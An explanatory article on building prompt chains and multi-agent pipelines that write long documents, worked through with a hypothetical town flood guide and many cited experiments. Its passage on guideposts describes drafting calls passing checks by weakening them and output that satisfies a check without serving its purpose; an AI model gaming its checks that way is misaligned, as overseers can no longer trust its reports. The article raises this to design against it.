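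The evidence favours assigning each decision to the person or the call that can make it well. The person should decide the reader, the purpose and any restrictions. The planning call can set the scope, length and standard of evidence, which have to be the same in every section, and mark its guesses so that the person can correct them. The drafting calls can mostly decide format and tone, with a few words about tone in the goal statement to keep the sections alike.

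### Contracts and the wording of criteria

Anthropic's specification was too general to test a program against, so before writing code for each stage, the generator agreed on a "contract" with the evaluator. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify the result. The evaluator checked that this was the right thing to build, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for the third stage, the tool's level editor, had 27 criteria, and the evaluator tested the running program against them.

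A chain that writes documents can use the same order. Before section 6 is drafted, one call proposes in a few lines what a reader will be able to do after reading it and how a reviewer could check that. A second call reviews the proposal and amends it. This adds at least two calls per section, or 16 for the flood guide, but it gives the reviewer a standard that doesn't depend on the draft. A reviewer who reads section 6 before deciding what it needed can easily think it's complete because it reads smoothly.

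The number of criteria shouldn't carry over. In a 1,500-word section, 27 criteria would mean one for every 55 words. Most such tests give a clear pass or fail for a program, whereas many judgements about prose are debatable. Models also miss more requirements when the list is long. In prompt experiments by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent of them, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent.

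Anthropic also found that the wording of criteria affects the work before any evaluation. For a related experiment on web page design, the engineer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator. Even the first designs, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. But phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", which the engineer meant to set a high standard, also acted as style instructions and pushed the designs towards one particular look.

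The same could happen with prose. With a guidepost such as "the authority of an official handbook", the drafts may fill up with numbered clauses and the passive voice. Describing what the reader must be able to do is safer than comparing the document to admired work.

### Rules for guideposts

A guidepost should be checkable, meaning that a reviewer can answer yes or no and point to the passage that supports the answer. "Clear and engaging" is not checkable because almost any draft could be said to meet it. An Anthropic engineer similarly found "Is this design beautiful?" hard to answer consistently, and instead asked whether the design followed written principles.

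An outline can also be too detailed. If it includes an invented timetable, such as buses leaving the school car park every 20 minutes, the timetable will pass review because it matches the outline. The general specification in Anthropic's harness was meant to prevent this kind of error.

Output can also satisfy a checkable guidepost without serving its purpose. In another of Anthropic's runs, the request was for a full music production program. The first version looked impressive, but users couldn't drag a clip along the timeline. A round later, the record button still switched on and off without recording anything. The program would have passed a check that it had a record button. Similarly, the sentence "Residents without a car should arrange transport in advance" satisfies a guidepost that section 6 must mention people without cars, but it doesn't tell them how to leave. A guidepost is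 harder to satisfy in this way if it describes something the reader can do.

There should be few guideposts, and they should cover what the model would otherwise get wrong. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best set of requirements to state in the prompt. This raised average accuracy on all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8 per cent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent. The program was most likely to drop requirements about format, because the models mostly met them anyway. No experiment gives an ideal number, but about five guideposts for a whole document leaves room for one or two more in each section's plan.

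Guideposts will sometimes conflict, so they need an order of priority. Some of the requirements that Yang and colleagues tested were hard to meet together, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other rules on format. Anthropic's engineer gave design quality and originality more weight than craft and functionality, because Claude already did well on the latter two. For a safety guide, a fixed ranking is better than weights, because a high score for readability shouldn't make up for dangerous advice.

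Finally, each guidepost needs a rule about who can change it. Johnson's example shows why guideposts can't all be permanent, since a chain that held to the original two tables would have produced a wrong page. But if drafting calls can change guideposts freely, the easiest way to pass a check is to weaken it, and a series of small changes like this can lead to goal drift. A reasonable rule is that a drafting call may record an objection in the state file, but only the person, or a planning call with new information from outside the chain, may change the guidepost. The harness then checks every finished section against the new version. This rule comes from reasoning about the two dangers, and no experiment supports it.

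### The flood guide's goal statement and guideposts

Suppose the person answers the three questions. The guide is for everyone in the town, about half of whom rent. People will work through it once. The town does have an emergency plan, and the person attaches it. The planning call can then write this goal statement:

> This guide is for adults in a coastal town of about 4,000 people. About half rent their homes, some have no car, and most have never seen a flood. After reading it, they can prepare their home in one weekend, and they know when and how to leave. It covers floods from the sea and from heavy rain, from preparation to the first week after the water goes down. It leaves out sea defences, planning law and local history. It has eight sections and about 12,000 words. Places, routes, times and phone numbers come from the town's emergency plan. The text has a marked blank wherever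 the plan has no answer. The tone is calm and plain. The population, the one-weekend limit and the readers' lack of experience are not yet confirmed.

Under the rule about blanks, the call that drafts section 6 can no longer invent a pick-up point such as the school car park. It has to take the location from the plan or leave a visible gap for the person to fill.

The five guideposts are in order of priority, so that the earlier one wins if two conflict:

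1. Between the second alert and the all-clear, no section tells readers to stay in their homes or go back to them. The only exception is section 7, for people who cannot leave.
2. Every place, route, time and phone number matches the emergency plan or appears as a marked blank.
3. From section 6 alone, a reader without a car can learn where to go, when to set out and what to do if no bus comes.
4. A tenant can do every job in sections 3 to 5 without permission, or the text explains whom to ask and what to do if the answer is no.
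5. Every job in sections 3 to 5 has a time estimate, and the total for one household is no more than 12 hours.

If the emergency plan has no pick-up point, guideposts 2 and 3 conflict. A drafting call given only guidepost 3 would probably invent a place. A call given both guideposts and their ranking leaves a blank, the section fails guidepost 3, and the harness reports the failure to the person. This is the right result because redrafting can't supply the missing fact.

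A planning call could easily have produced a sixth guidepost such as "Section 5 gives comprehensive, practical advice on supplies." Two reviewers could disagree about whether a draft meets it, and most would pass the draft. Changing it to "Section 5 lists at least 20 items" makes it checkable, but a draft can then pass by padding the list with, for example, four kinds of torch. Writing out the whole list in the guidepost is too prescriptive, because the guide will then lack anything the planning call left out, such as a tin opener.

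A better version is "Using section 5 alone, a household of four can pack for three days without power or tap water and tell what to take if they can carry only one bag." To check it, the reviewing call writes a packing list using only that section. If the list requires a guess about how much water to pack, the section fails.

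## Choosing the stages and dividing the work

The 27-call chain writes an outline of the flood guide and then finishes one section at a time. A single call, eight drafting calls running at once, or a group of agents with a coordinator could also write the guide. This table compares the options for a 12,000-word guide, at the prices that Noqta, a tutorial site, lists for Claude Fable 5: $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

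| Arrangement | Calls | Cost | Words written one after another | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long call | 1 | $0.80 | 12,000 | Nothing checks the text before the end |
| Outline, then sections in order | 27 | $2.80 | 28,000 | Later sections inherit early mistakes |
| Outline, then sections in parallel | 27 | $2.80 | 4,800 | Sections repeat or contradict each other |
| Sections in order, with the outline revised after each of the first seven | 34 | $3.30 | 34,000 | Finished sections no longer match the plan |
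| Coordinator with specialist writers | Varies | Varies | Varies | Details get lost between agents |

The costs leave out any reasoning the model writes before its answer, which can be longer than the answer. The fourth column is a rough guide to the waiting time, with calls that run at the same time counted once. For the parallel chain, it is the sum of the goal statement, the outline, one draft, one review, one revision and the final review. That chain would finish in less than half the time of the single call, although it produces more than twice as much text.

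### One long call

Output limits no longer require splitting a document the size of the flood guide, which needs about 16,000 tokens. According to Noqta, Claude Sonnet 5 can return 64,000 tokens in one reply and Fable 5 can return 128,000, or about 96,000 words.

With a single call, the model also has the first seven sections in its context word for word when it writes section 8. In a chain that passes along a state file instead, the model can miss the rule about the second alert if the file leaves it out.

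The drawback is that nobody can step in during a single pass. Zhang and colleagues point out that it has no stage at which anything checks the text. If the model wrongly treats the readers as homeowners in the first paragraph, the person who requested the document won't find out until 12,000 words later.

Single calls also tend to run short. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which models asked for 4,000 characters often stopped near 2,000. In Song's own experiment on book-length texts, with a newer model, a single call produced 10,630 characters on average, while the averages for four methods that planned first ranged from 12,449 to 28,307.

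### Writing an outline first

Song ran seven writing methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and scored the outlines separately from the finished texts. Three methods had no planning stage: a single call, a single call with an instruction to think step by step, and a loop that revised its own answer. The other four planned first. SuperWriter, for example, lists every paragraph and assigns it a word count, while StoryWriter generates a series of events and then arranges them.

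The single call's outlines scored 2.76 out of 5, and SuperWriter's scored 4.36, the best of the seven. The scores for the finished texts were much closer. The single call ranked first on one set of criteria, with 6.70 out of 10 against SuperWriter's 6.61, and SuperWriter ranked first on another, with 6.50 against 6.07.

These gaps are weak evidence in either direction. Each average for the finished texts comes from nine texts, and the scores had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 2 points. The model that wrote the texts also judged them. Song also reversed the usual task by giving each method an existing story or article to outline, so a method earned points for following a source, and the flood guide has no source to follow. The single call has no outline format of its own, so it isn't clear what its 2.76 measures.

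An appendix scores outlines from a larger sample of about 89 cases on a ten-point scale, and most of the difference disappears. Averaged over three text lengths, the single call scores 6.4, SuperWriter scores 6.8, and CogWriter, which drafts a plan and then revises it, scores 6.0. Methods with better outlines tended to produce better texts, but the rank correlations were moderate, between 0.43 and 0.58.

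A better reason to write an outline is that, like the goal statement, it is quick and inexpensive to correct. At Fable 5's prices, the flood guide's outline costs about 6 cents, and a person can read it in a few minutes.

For a whole book, one outline may be too coarse. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes plans made of increasingly detailed summaries, from a description of the book down to its chapters and scenes. The researchers derived such plans from public-domain novels and trained a model to write the original novels from them. The trained model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of writing quality. The researchers stress that a consistent plot doesn't guarantee good prose. Stories from ordinary chat models often explain characters' motives too much and settle conflicts too directly, and a more detailed plan doesn't fix either fault.

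### Sections in order or in parallel

Writing in order lets each section build on the earlier ones, but it can also carry their mistakes forward. Gazzaev, Gavrilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffResearch* that when a system writes a research report section by section, an early error in the structure can spread through the rest because the writer has little chance to go back when new evidence arrives. In the flood guide, sections 7 and 8 repeat a wrong pick-up point from section 6 because they build on that section.

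Writing the sections in parallel stops that kind of spread, because no drafting call reads another's work. A mistake in the outline still reaches all eight sections, and anything the outline leaves open gets decided up to eight times. For example, section 5 (supplies) and section 7 (staying put) both need a figure for how much water to store. One might give two litres per person per day and the other four, and both would probably explain how to store it. Reviewing one section at a time can't catch the contradiction or the repetition, since each section is fine by itself.

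A chain can combine the two arrangements. Sections 2 and 6 contain most of the facts that other sections rely on, namely what the alerts mean and how to leave town. If the chain finishes those two first and then drafts the other six at the same time, the waiting time is about 8,200 words, still less than for the single call. The calls that draft the other six can then copy the facts instead of inventing them. No experiment has tested this division, and sections 5 and 7 could still give different figures for water unless the outline provides one.

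Switching to a faster type of model can also save time, as parallel drafting does. Gazzaev and colleagues measured each stage of a report-writing pipeline. With an ordinary model, planning took 39 seconds on average, writing took 60, and retrieving sources took 4. They then switched to a diffusion model, which produces a rough version of the whole text and refines it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Planning and writing then took about 4 to 5 seconds each, and a judge model scored the reports about the same as before.

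Those reports were only about 1,000 words long. In a manual check of ten reports from both kinds of model, the retrieved evidence fully supported just 14 of 50 sampled claims. The experiment shows that writing can be much faster without losing quality, but the quality was not high.

### AutoFiction, a novel in about 200 jobs

The University of Maryland's *Autofiction*, by Chau Minh Pham, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer, is an open pipeline that writes novels with parallel drafting and several layers of review. The team wanted to study how readers respond to long AI-written fiction. A person writes the premise, and agents do the rest:

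| Stage | What happens | Model in the most recent novels |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | An agent plans the book and each chapter | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Drafting | Agents write the chapters in parallel | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Chapter review | Agents look for faults in single chapters | GPT-5.4 |
| Whole-book review | An agent reads the full manuscript | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cross-chapter audit | An agent searches for repetition and inconsistency | Claude Opus 4.6 |
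| Revision of structure and prose | Agents act on the combined findings | GPT-5.4 |
| Revision of dialogue | A separate pass over the characters' speech | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The steps from chapter review to revision can run more than once. A typical novel of 18 chapters with two such rounds takes about 200 jobs and costs $120 to $250, or $7 to $14 a chapter. Drafting takes only 18 of those jobs. Two rounds of chapter reviews add 36, and revision adds 108 if each chapter gets separate passes for structure, prose and dialogue in each round.

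Every job runs in a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that can read, search and edit a folder of files. This access matters most in the cross-chapter audit, where the agent uses a text-search command to count how often a phrase or pattern occurs in the manuscript instead of estimating from memory. In a novel where 18 agents wrote without seeing each other's chapters, a count can show that nine chapters end with someone looking out of a window.

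The University of Maryland team chose the models based on its own tests. Claude found more genuine problems than Codex when reviewing the whole book. The team gave Claude the dialogue pass because characters' voices came out better when the model that had drafted them also revised them. The team adds that any combination of the two models can work.

The agents share planning files to keep the chapters written in parallel consistent. Autofiction's *Artifacts*, an archive of the project's output, includes chapter specifications, a style guide, a continuity sheet and a packet of findings for each chapter that needed revision. People rewrote prompts, fixed faults in the pipeline, restarted failed runs and manually rescued a small number of books, but no one edited the text of the novels.

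*AutoFiction*, the project's paper, reports the first reader feedback on a site with 41 books. Readers found interesting concepts and descriptions, but the novels often lacked long-range coherence and good prose, with repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue. Repetition is an expected fault of parallel drafting, and the pipeline's reviews check for it specifically.

This suggests that faults from writing chapters separately are hard to remove afterwards, even when most of the budget goes to review and revision. It doesn't prove that parallel drafting was the cause, because the project has no matching set of novels written in order, and many of the 41 came from earlier versions of the pipeline that lacked some of the stages.

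### Questions before the outline and an audit after the draft

An outline from a single planning call contains only what occurred to the model at that moment. STORM, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to write Wikipedia-style articles, adds research before the outline. Zhang and colleagues describe its steps:

1. It surveys existing articles on related topics.
2. It identifies several perspectives on the subject.
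3. It simulates conversations between Wikipedia writers and experts.
4. It writes an outline.
5. It drafts the sections, using the references it has retrieved.

For the flood guide, the perspectives might be those of an emergency planner, an insurer and a tenant. A simulated writer with the tenant's interests might ask who pays for flood barriers on a rented house. The outline could then include a heading on that question, which a planning call focused on homeowners would leave out.

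Zhang and colleagues thought STORM checked its intermediate results too little and tied research and writing too closely together. Their system, GEIS, splits the work into "skills", instruction files that the model loads only when a task needs them. The writing skill restates the request and writes down its assumptions before it plans, drafts, audits and refines the article. Other skills collect evidence from the web and make diagrams.

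On 20 topics, a judge model gave GEIS an average of 28.2 out of 35 for structure and STORM 22.6. The gap in content scores was smaller, 30.6 to 28.4. STORM's simulated conversations sometimes found historical or technical angles that made it competitive on depth, but its process didn't require a conclusion. GEIS also scored 82.1 out of 100, compared with 74.1 for a direct draft by the same model. GEIS had web research and illustrations as well as extra stages, so the 8-point difference can't all be attributed to the stages.

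GEIS has another loop that changes the process rather than a single article. A model read the judge's reports on all 20 articles, identified recurring faults and wrote eight permanent rules to address them, such as a minimum number of sources and a mandatory conclusion. GEIS then rewrote every article under the new rules. The average score rose by about 4 points, and almost all of the gain was in content.

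Since the rules came from the same 20 topics, the gain on a new topic could be smaller. The only three articles that got worse were the ones that had scored highest before the change. Some of the decline may be chance, because unusually high scores tend to fall on a second attempt. But Zhang and colleagues found that the article on autonomous agents had lost academic depth and references, and that the one on microservices had lost some of its practical structure. Because rules that improve thin articles can damage good ones, a chain that applies them to every draft needs a way to keep the earlier version.

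### Changing the plan while writing

A fixed outline can't be changed to reflect what comes up during drafting. Suppose the draft of section 4 explains that most useful work on a rented house needs the landlord's permission. The guide may then need a page on how to ask for permission, but no section plan includes one.

One solution is to revise the outline after each section. For the flood guide, this takes seven more calls and costs about 50 cents. DOME, one of the methods Song compared, develops its outline during the writing. Song cites DOME's original paper as reporting 15 to 27 per cent fewer contradictions than two earlier methods, including *Re3*. Song's own test can't confirm this because it used a simplified version of DOME for two of the three text lengths.

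Another option is to let the model choose the order of the stages. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test framework, RAVEL, in which the model decides when to outline, draft and edit. As with any agent, the number of calls is then hard to predict, and the model can skip a stage that a fixed chain would always carry out.

When a replanning call changes the outline, finished sections can stop matching it. For example, if the call moves insurance from section 3 to section 8 after section 3 is finished, the document explains insurance twice. It is safer to let the call change only the plans for unwritten sections and have it list any finished sections that the change affects. The harness can then send those sections back for revision. The replanning call should not be able to change the goal statement, for the same reason that drafting calls shouldn't change guideposts.

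### Forty-five finished plans that could not run

Adding stages doesn't help if each one checks only the format of the previous stage's output. In *Authoring for Living Worlds*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) wanted to turn stories into short films inside a video game, where a program acts out a detailed plan of every character's movements. They first used GPT-5 to build a six-stage chain that wrote a concept, cast the characters, chose locations, prepared the set, wrote a screenplay and worked out every scene in detail. If a stage returned an error or an invalid file, the harness retried it up to three times.

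The chain completed 45 of 50 plans. The stories were coherent and the characters had motives, but the game engine could not run any of the plans. In 21 plans, a character who was already sitting sat down again without standing up. Eight plans used slightly wrong names for actions, such as "LookAtWatch" for "LookAtTheWatch", and in five a character put down something they had never picked up. Some plans required a laptop in a living room, where the game has no laptops.

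The prompt for the last stage contained about 3,800 lines of rules, with examples, but GPT-5's output still broke rules that were stated there word for word. Each choice was reasonable by itself, but the plan gradually became inconsistent about who was where and what they were holding. Repairing the plan afterwards didn't work, because correcting one action changed the situation that later actions depended on.

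Cudlenco and colleagues concluded that the model should decide what happens in the story and an ordinary program should decide what is allowed. In their second version, an agent builds each scene through more than 30 tools. If a character sits down at a desk with a laptop, the tools list the actions now possible, such as opening the laptop or standing up, and reject anything else with an explanation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a much cheaper model, 20 of 25 plans ran. The other five followed the rules but crashed or stalled in the engine. The second version also used different agents and source stories, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement, but a better model can't explain it.

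A document doesn't have to run in an engine, so a chain with the same weakness would have delivered all 45 flood guides, and they would have read well. Part of the solution also works for documents. The harness can take the places, routes and phone numbers from the town's emergency plan and give each one a label. The drafting call writes the label where the fact belongs, and a program inserts the text or rejects a label that doesn't exist. The call can still choose the wrong route, or type an invented one into the prose without a label, but a program can easily search for the second error. No comparable program can decide whether the advice is clear or the tone is calm.

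### One agent or several

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice a day apart. Yan (2025), of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for a single agent in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*. In Yan's example, a request for a copy of the game Flappy Bird is split between two agents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

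Giving both agents the full request helps, but not enough. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, such as the visual style, and agents that can't see each other's work will make those decisions differently. Yan therefore recommended one agent with one continuous context. When the work outgrows the context window, another model can compress the history into its main decisions, though Yan admitted this is hard to get right.

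Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* argues for using several agents. A lead agent plans the research, saves its plan and starts a few subagents, often three to five at once. Each subagent searches with its own context and returns its findings. The lead agent decides whether more research is needed and writes the report, then a separate agent matches the claims to sources. On Anthropic's internal research questions, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. For example, a single agent searching step by step failed to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

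The group also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in results. A single agent allowed the same number of tokens might therefore have closed much of the gap.

Experiments suggest that, given the same number of tokens, one agent does as well as several or better, at least on some tasks. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* summarises these experiments, which used Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that take several steps of reasoning. It also reports that independent agents multiplied errors 17.2-fold compared with a single agent, and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold. The summary is second-hand and none of the experiments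 it describes tested long documents, so these factors shouldn't be used to predict how many mistakes a flood guide will contain. The lower figure with a coordinator does fit Yan's argument, because a coordinator can notice when two agents have made incompatible decisions.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and one agent writes the report. Anthropic also called multi-agent systems a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), a follow-up published ten months later, reported that Cognition now used several agents successfully, as long as only one of them wrote. The others searched, reviewed or gave advice. Groups of agents writing in parallel were still little used. AutoFiction is an exception, and its readers complained about repetition, which is the kind of result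 Yan would predict.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) is more cautious than the company's 2025 post. It reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task, and that some teams spent months on elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. It also says that several agents often take longer than one. The 2025 post claimed time savings of up to 90 per cent, but that figure compared parallel searches with the same kind of searches done in sequence, whereas a single agent often finishes sooner because it does less work.

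If several agents are worth using, the work has to be divided between them. Anthropic advises dividing it by context, so that one agent does all the jobs that need the same knowledge. Many teams instead divide it by role, as a human office would, with a planner, a writer and an editor. When Anthropic tried this in a software experiment, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work, and information deteriorated with each hand-off. Checking is an exception, since a reviewer with clear criteria doesn't need to know how the text was written.

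Coordinators can cause problems by giving vague briefs. When the coordinator in Anthropic's research system told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others ran the same searches on current supply chains. A good brief gives each agent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and the limits of its task. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds that the coordinator can become a bottleneck. If one agent finds something that affects another's work, the coordinator has to notice it and pass it on, and details often get lost in the summaries. Letting agents write to a shared file avoids the bottleneck, but they may then duplicate work or keep responding to each other's notes until something stops them.

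Newer models may coordinate better. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable. But a larger team can still make incompatible decisions, and there isn't much work to divide in a 12,000-word guide.

For the flood guide, the evidence supports splitting the reading among several agents but not the writing. Separate agents can study the emergency plan, the insurance rules and the local flood maps at the same time, each with instructions of a few lines. One agent or fixed chain then writes the sections in order from their findings. If the writing has to be split, sections 6 and 7 should go to the same agent, because both depend on what the second alert means and on what happens if no bus comes. Section 3, on insurance and papers, can safely go to another agent.

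## What to pass from one call to the next

When the flood guide's chain reaches section 6, five sections are finished, about 7,500 words in all. The harness can pass on all of that text, a summary of it, passages picked out by a search, or short structured records such as "Leave at the second alert." At Claude Fable 5's price for input, the choices compare like this (the last three lengths are invented):

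| Hand-off | Words passed to section 6 | Cost to read | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7,500 | 10 cents | Nothing, but the model can overlook a fact |
| Summary | 400 | 0.5 cents | Exact figures and exceptions |
| Selected passages | 600 | 0.8 cents | Anything the search doesn't match |
| Structured records | 250 | 0.3 cents | Anything nobody recorded, and the style of the prose |

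Writing summaries and records also takes compute. A search takes little, but a search for "leaving" would miss a sentence in section 3 that uses "evacuate".

### Passing everything

For a document of this size, passing everything is affordable. The eight drafting calls would include a total of 42,000 words of earlier sections, for about 56 cents. But that total grows roughly with the square of the document's length. A 100,000-word novel in 40 equal chapters would need 1.95 million words of input, or about $26, to draft each chapter once. Providers charge much less for text they have cached from an earlier call, which lowers both costs.

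Models also generate text more slowly when the context is long. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested several open models on a desktop computer and found that some took about twice as long to produce each token at the longest contexts as at the shortest.

How much a longer input reduces accuracy depends on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some models that were equally good at finding a fact in a long text differed at tracking something that changed, and performance on such tracking tasks fell as the input grew. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on the easier tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Combining facts from several documents seems especially difficult. *How Much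 Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that one older open-weight model, Qwen3 Coder, scored 93 per cent on such questions at 32,000 tokens and 61 per cent at 200,000.

These results matter more for books than for the flood guide, which is only 16,000 tokens long. They still suggest that a model may fail to detect a contradiction between two sections even when every section is in its context.

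### Compaction and resets

An agent in one continuous session has a related problem, because its context fills with drafts, searches and tool results. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part of the session and the summary replaces it. Docker's agent software does this by default when the session fills 90 per cent of the context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) lists two other methods, keeping only the most recent material or having a small model delete the less informative words. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide, also covers clearing old tool results, such as web pages the agent has already read.

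As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that compaction discards no longer reaches later steps. *KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be safe for every purpose. If $C(H)$ is the compacted version of a history $H$, two different histories can have the same compacted version:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

When a summary fits more than one version of an earlier section, a later call that receives only the summary cannot determine which version was written. For example, "Section 2 explains the alerts and when to leave" is accurate whether the section tells readers to leave at the first alert or wait for the second. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first. In a safety guide, those are often the most important details.

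Studies seem to disagree about how much harm compaction does. *You don't need long context* found that frequent compaction reduced leading models' accuracy little or not at all on a broad range of long tasks. But in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of an agent's three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two after the tenth. These findings can both be true because agents can reread files on disk, which often contain most of what the task requires, but they can't recover a rule this way if it appeared only in the conversation. In real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

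An agent writing the flood guide would probably keep its chapters but lose the instruction "never invent a phone number", or even the guide's original purpose. The harness can prevent this by copying the goal statement and guideposts word for word into every call. Saving the full history to a file is less reliable. In the same tests, it did not consistently beat an ordinary summary, perhaps because the agent has to notice that something is missing before it looks in the file. Anthropic's Managed Agents also keeps a complete log outside the context, and the harness can retrieve any part of the session from it.

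In a context reset, the harness clears the context instead of compacting it, then starts a new agent from a written hand-off that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used resets to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending its work too early, a habit its engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction wasn't enough, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still rush to finish. Resets solved the problem, but they made the harness more complex, used more tokens and took more time. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed them, so Anthropic ran each agent in one session with automatic compaction.

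If a model wraps up a document early, the final sections will probably be much shorter than planned, which a word count can detect. Even with better models, a fixed chain still needs a hand-off between calls, because each of its 27 calls starts with an empty context.

### How often models contradict themselves

The main danger of a poor hand-off is that one section contradicts another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench to measure this in fiction. It has 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and it sorts contradictions into five categories and 19 subtypes. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the flood guide:

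| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates and times, durations, simultaneous events, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements | Section 2 promises advice on pets that never comes |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities | A family with no car in section 6 drives home in section 8 |
| World and setting | Core rules, social norms, geography | Church Hill is dry in section 1 and under water in section 6 |
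| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | The council's helpline has two names |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, shifts in style | "You" becomes "residents" halfway through |

A checking program built on OpenAI's o4-mini picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes both sides of each contradiction. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words. For a story with $e$ errors and $w$ words, it is

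$$\frac{e}{w/10{,}000}$$

Two contradictions in the 12,000-word flood guide would give a score of about 1.7.

Li and colleagues tested 33 systems, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 did best, with 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.52, and the worst system scored 3.66. Two systems that write in several steps, SuperWriter and DOME, scored 0.67 and 1.03, so extra steps don't guarantee consistency.

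Errors in facts and timelines were the most common. For most of the subtypes whose positions the researchers measured, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through the story and the contradiction at 34 to 49 per cent. The gaps were widest for contradictions about geography and dates, at about 30 per cent of the story, or between two and three sections of the flood guide. A reviewer who sees only the current section and the one before it would miss many of these. When the perspective switched, the conflicting passages were usually within 5 per cent of each other, so a reviewer could catch the switch within a single section.

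These scores are probably too low, because the checker misses many errors. It found 550 of the 1,000 contradictions that the researchers planted in 200 stories, and 88 per cent of the errors it reported were real. Two professional web novelists found fewer than a fifth of the planted contradictions, so a human read-through isn't a dependable safeguard either. The benchmark also counts deliberate plot twists as errors. Guides don't have plot twists, but nobody has tested the checker on them.

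### Narrative state tracking

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, replaced the usual summary with structured records. Their system, NSTAgent, writes a novel chapter by chapter from a fixed outline. After chapter $t$, its state is

$$s_t = (C_t, P_t, F_t)$$

where $C_t$ describes each character's current situation, $P_t$ lists past events that matter later and aren't in the outline, and $F_t$ lists what the story still owes the reader, such as an unanswered question. After each chapter, the model submits an update. A new description of a character replaces the old one, and new events join the list. The last part changes as follows:

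$$F_t = (F_{t-1} \cup \Delta_t^{+}) \setminus \Delta_t^{-}$$

Here $\Delta_t^{+}$ contains the promises the chapter makes, and $\Delta_t^{-}$ those it keeps. A promise stays on the list until a chapter fulfils it.

The call for each chapter gets the request, the outline and the state, but none of the earlier prose. The model can open up to three earlier chapters, run up to five searches and make up to three corrections to finished text. The harness rejects any chapter more than 20 per cent above or below its planned length.

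Wan and Chen compared this with a rolling summary, which a model rewrites after every chapter. Both methods used the same outlines. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Writing model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tracked state | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
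| GPT-5.6 Luna, tracked state | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

These numbers can't be compared with the ConStory-Bench scores above, because a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the judging and the table counts every contradiction it reported. The judge looked for contradictions only in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story, since a judge reading a whole novel misses more as the novel gets longer. It also reported a contradiction in a quarter of the control passages that had none, and no human readers took part.

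The comparison between methods is more reliable than the totals. At 10,000 words, close to the length of the flood guide, the stronger model did as well with a summary as with a tracked state. The tracked state helped it only in longer stories. A single call, which has everything written so far in its context, did significantly worse than the tracked state at 10,000 words, scoring 9.3 with DeepSeek and 8.0 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Having the full text in context didn't prevent contradictions, though the single call also had no separate outline, which may explain some of the gap.

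The tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters mattered about as much as the state. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek, removing the state raised the score from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools raised it to 9.8.

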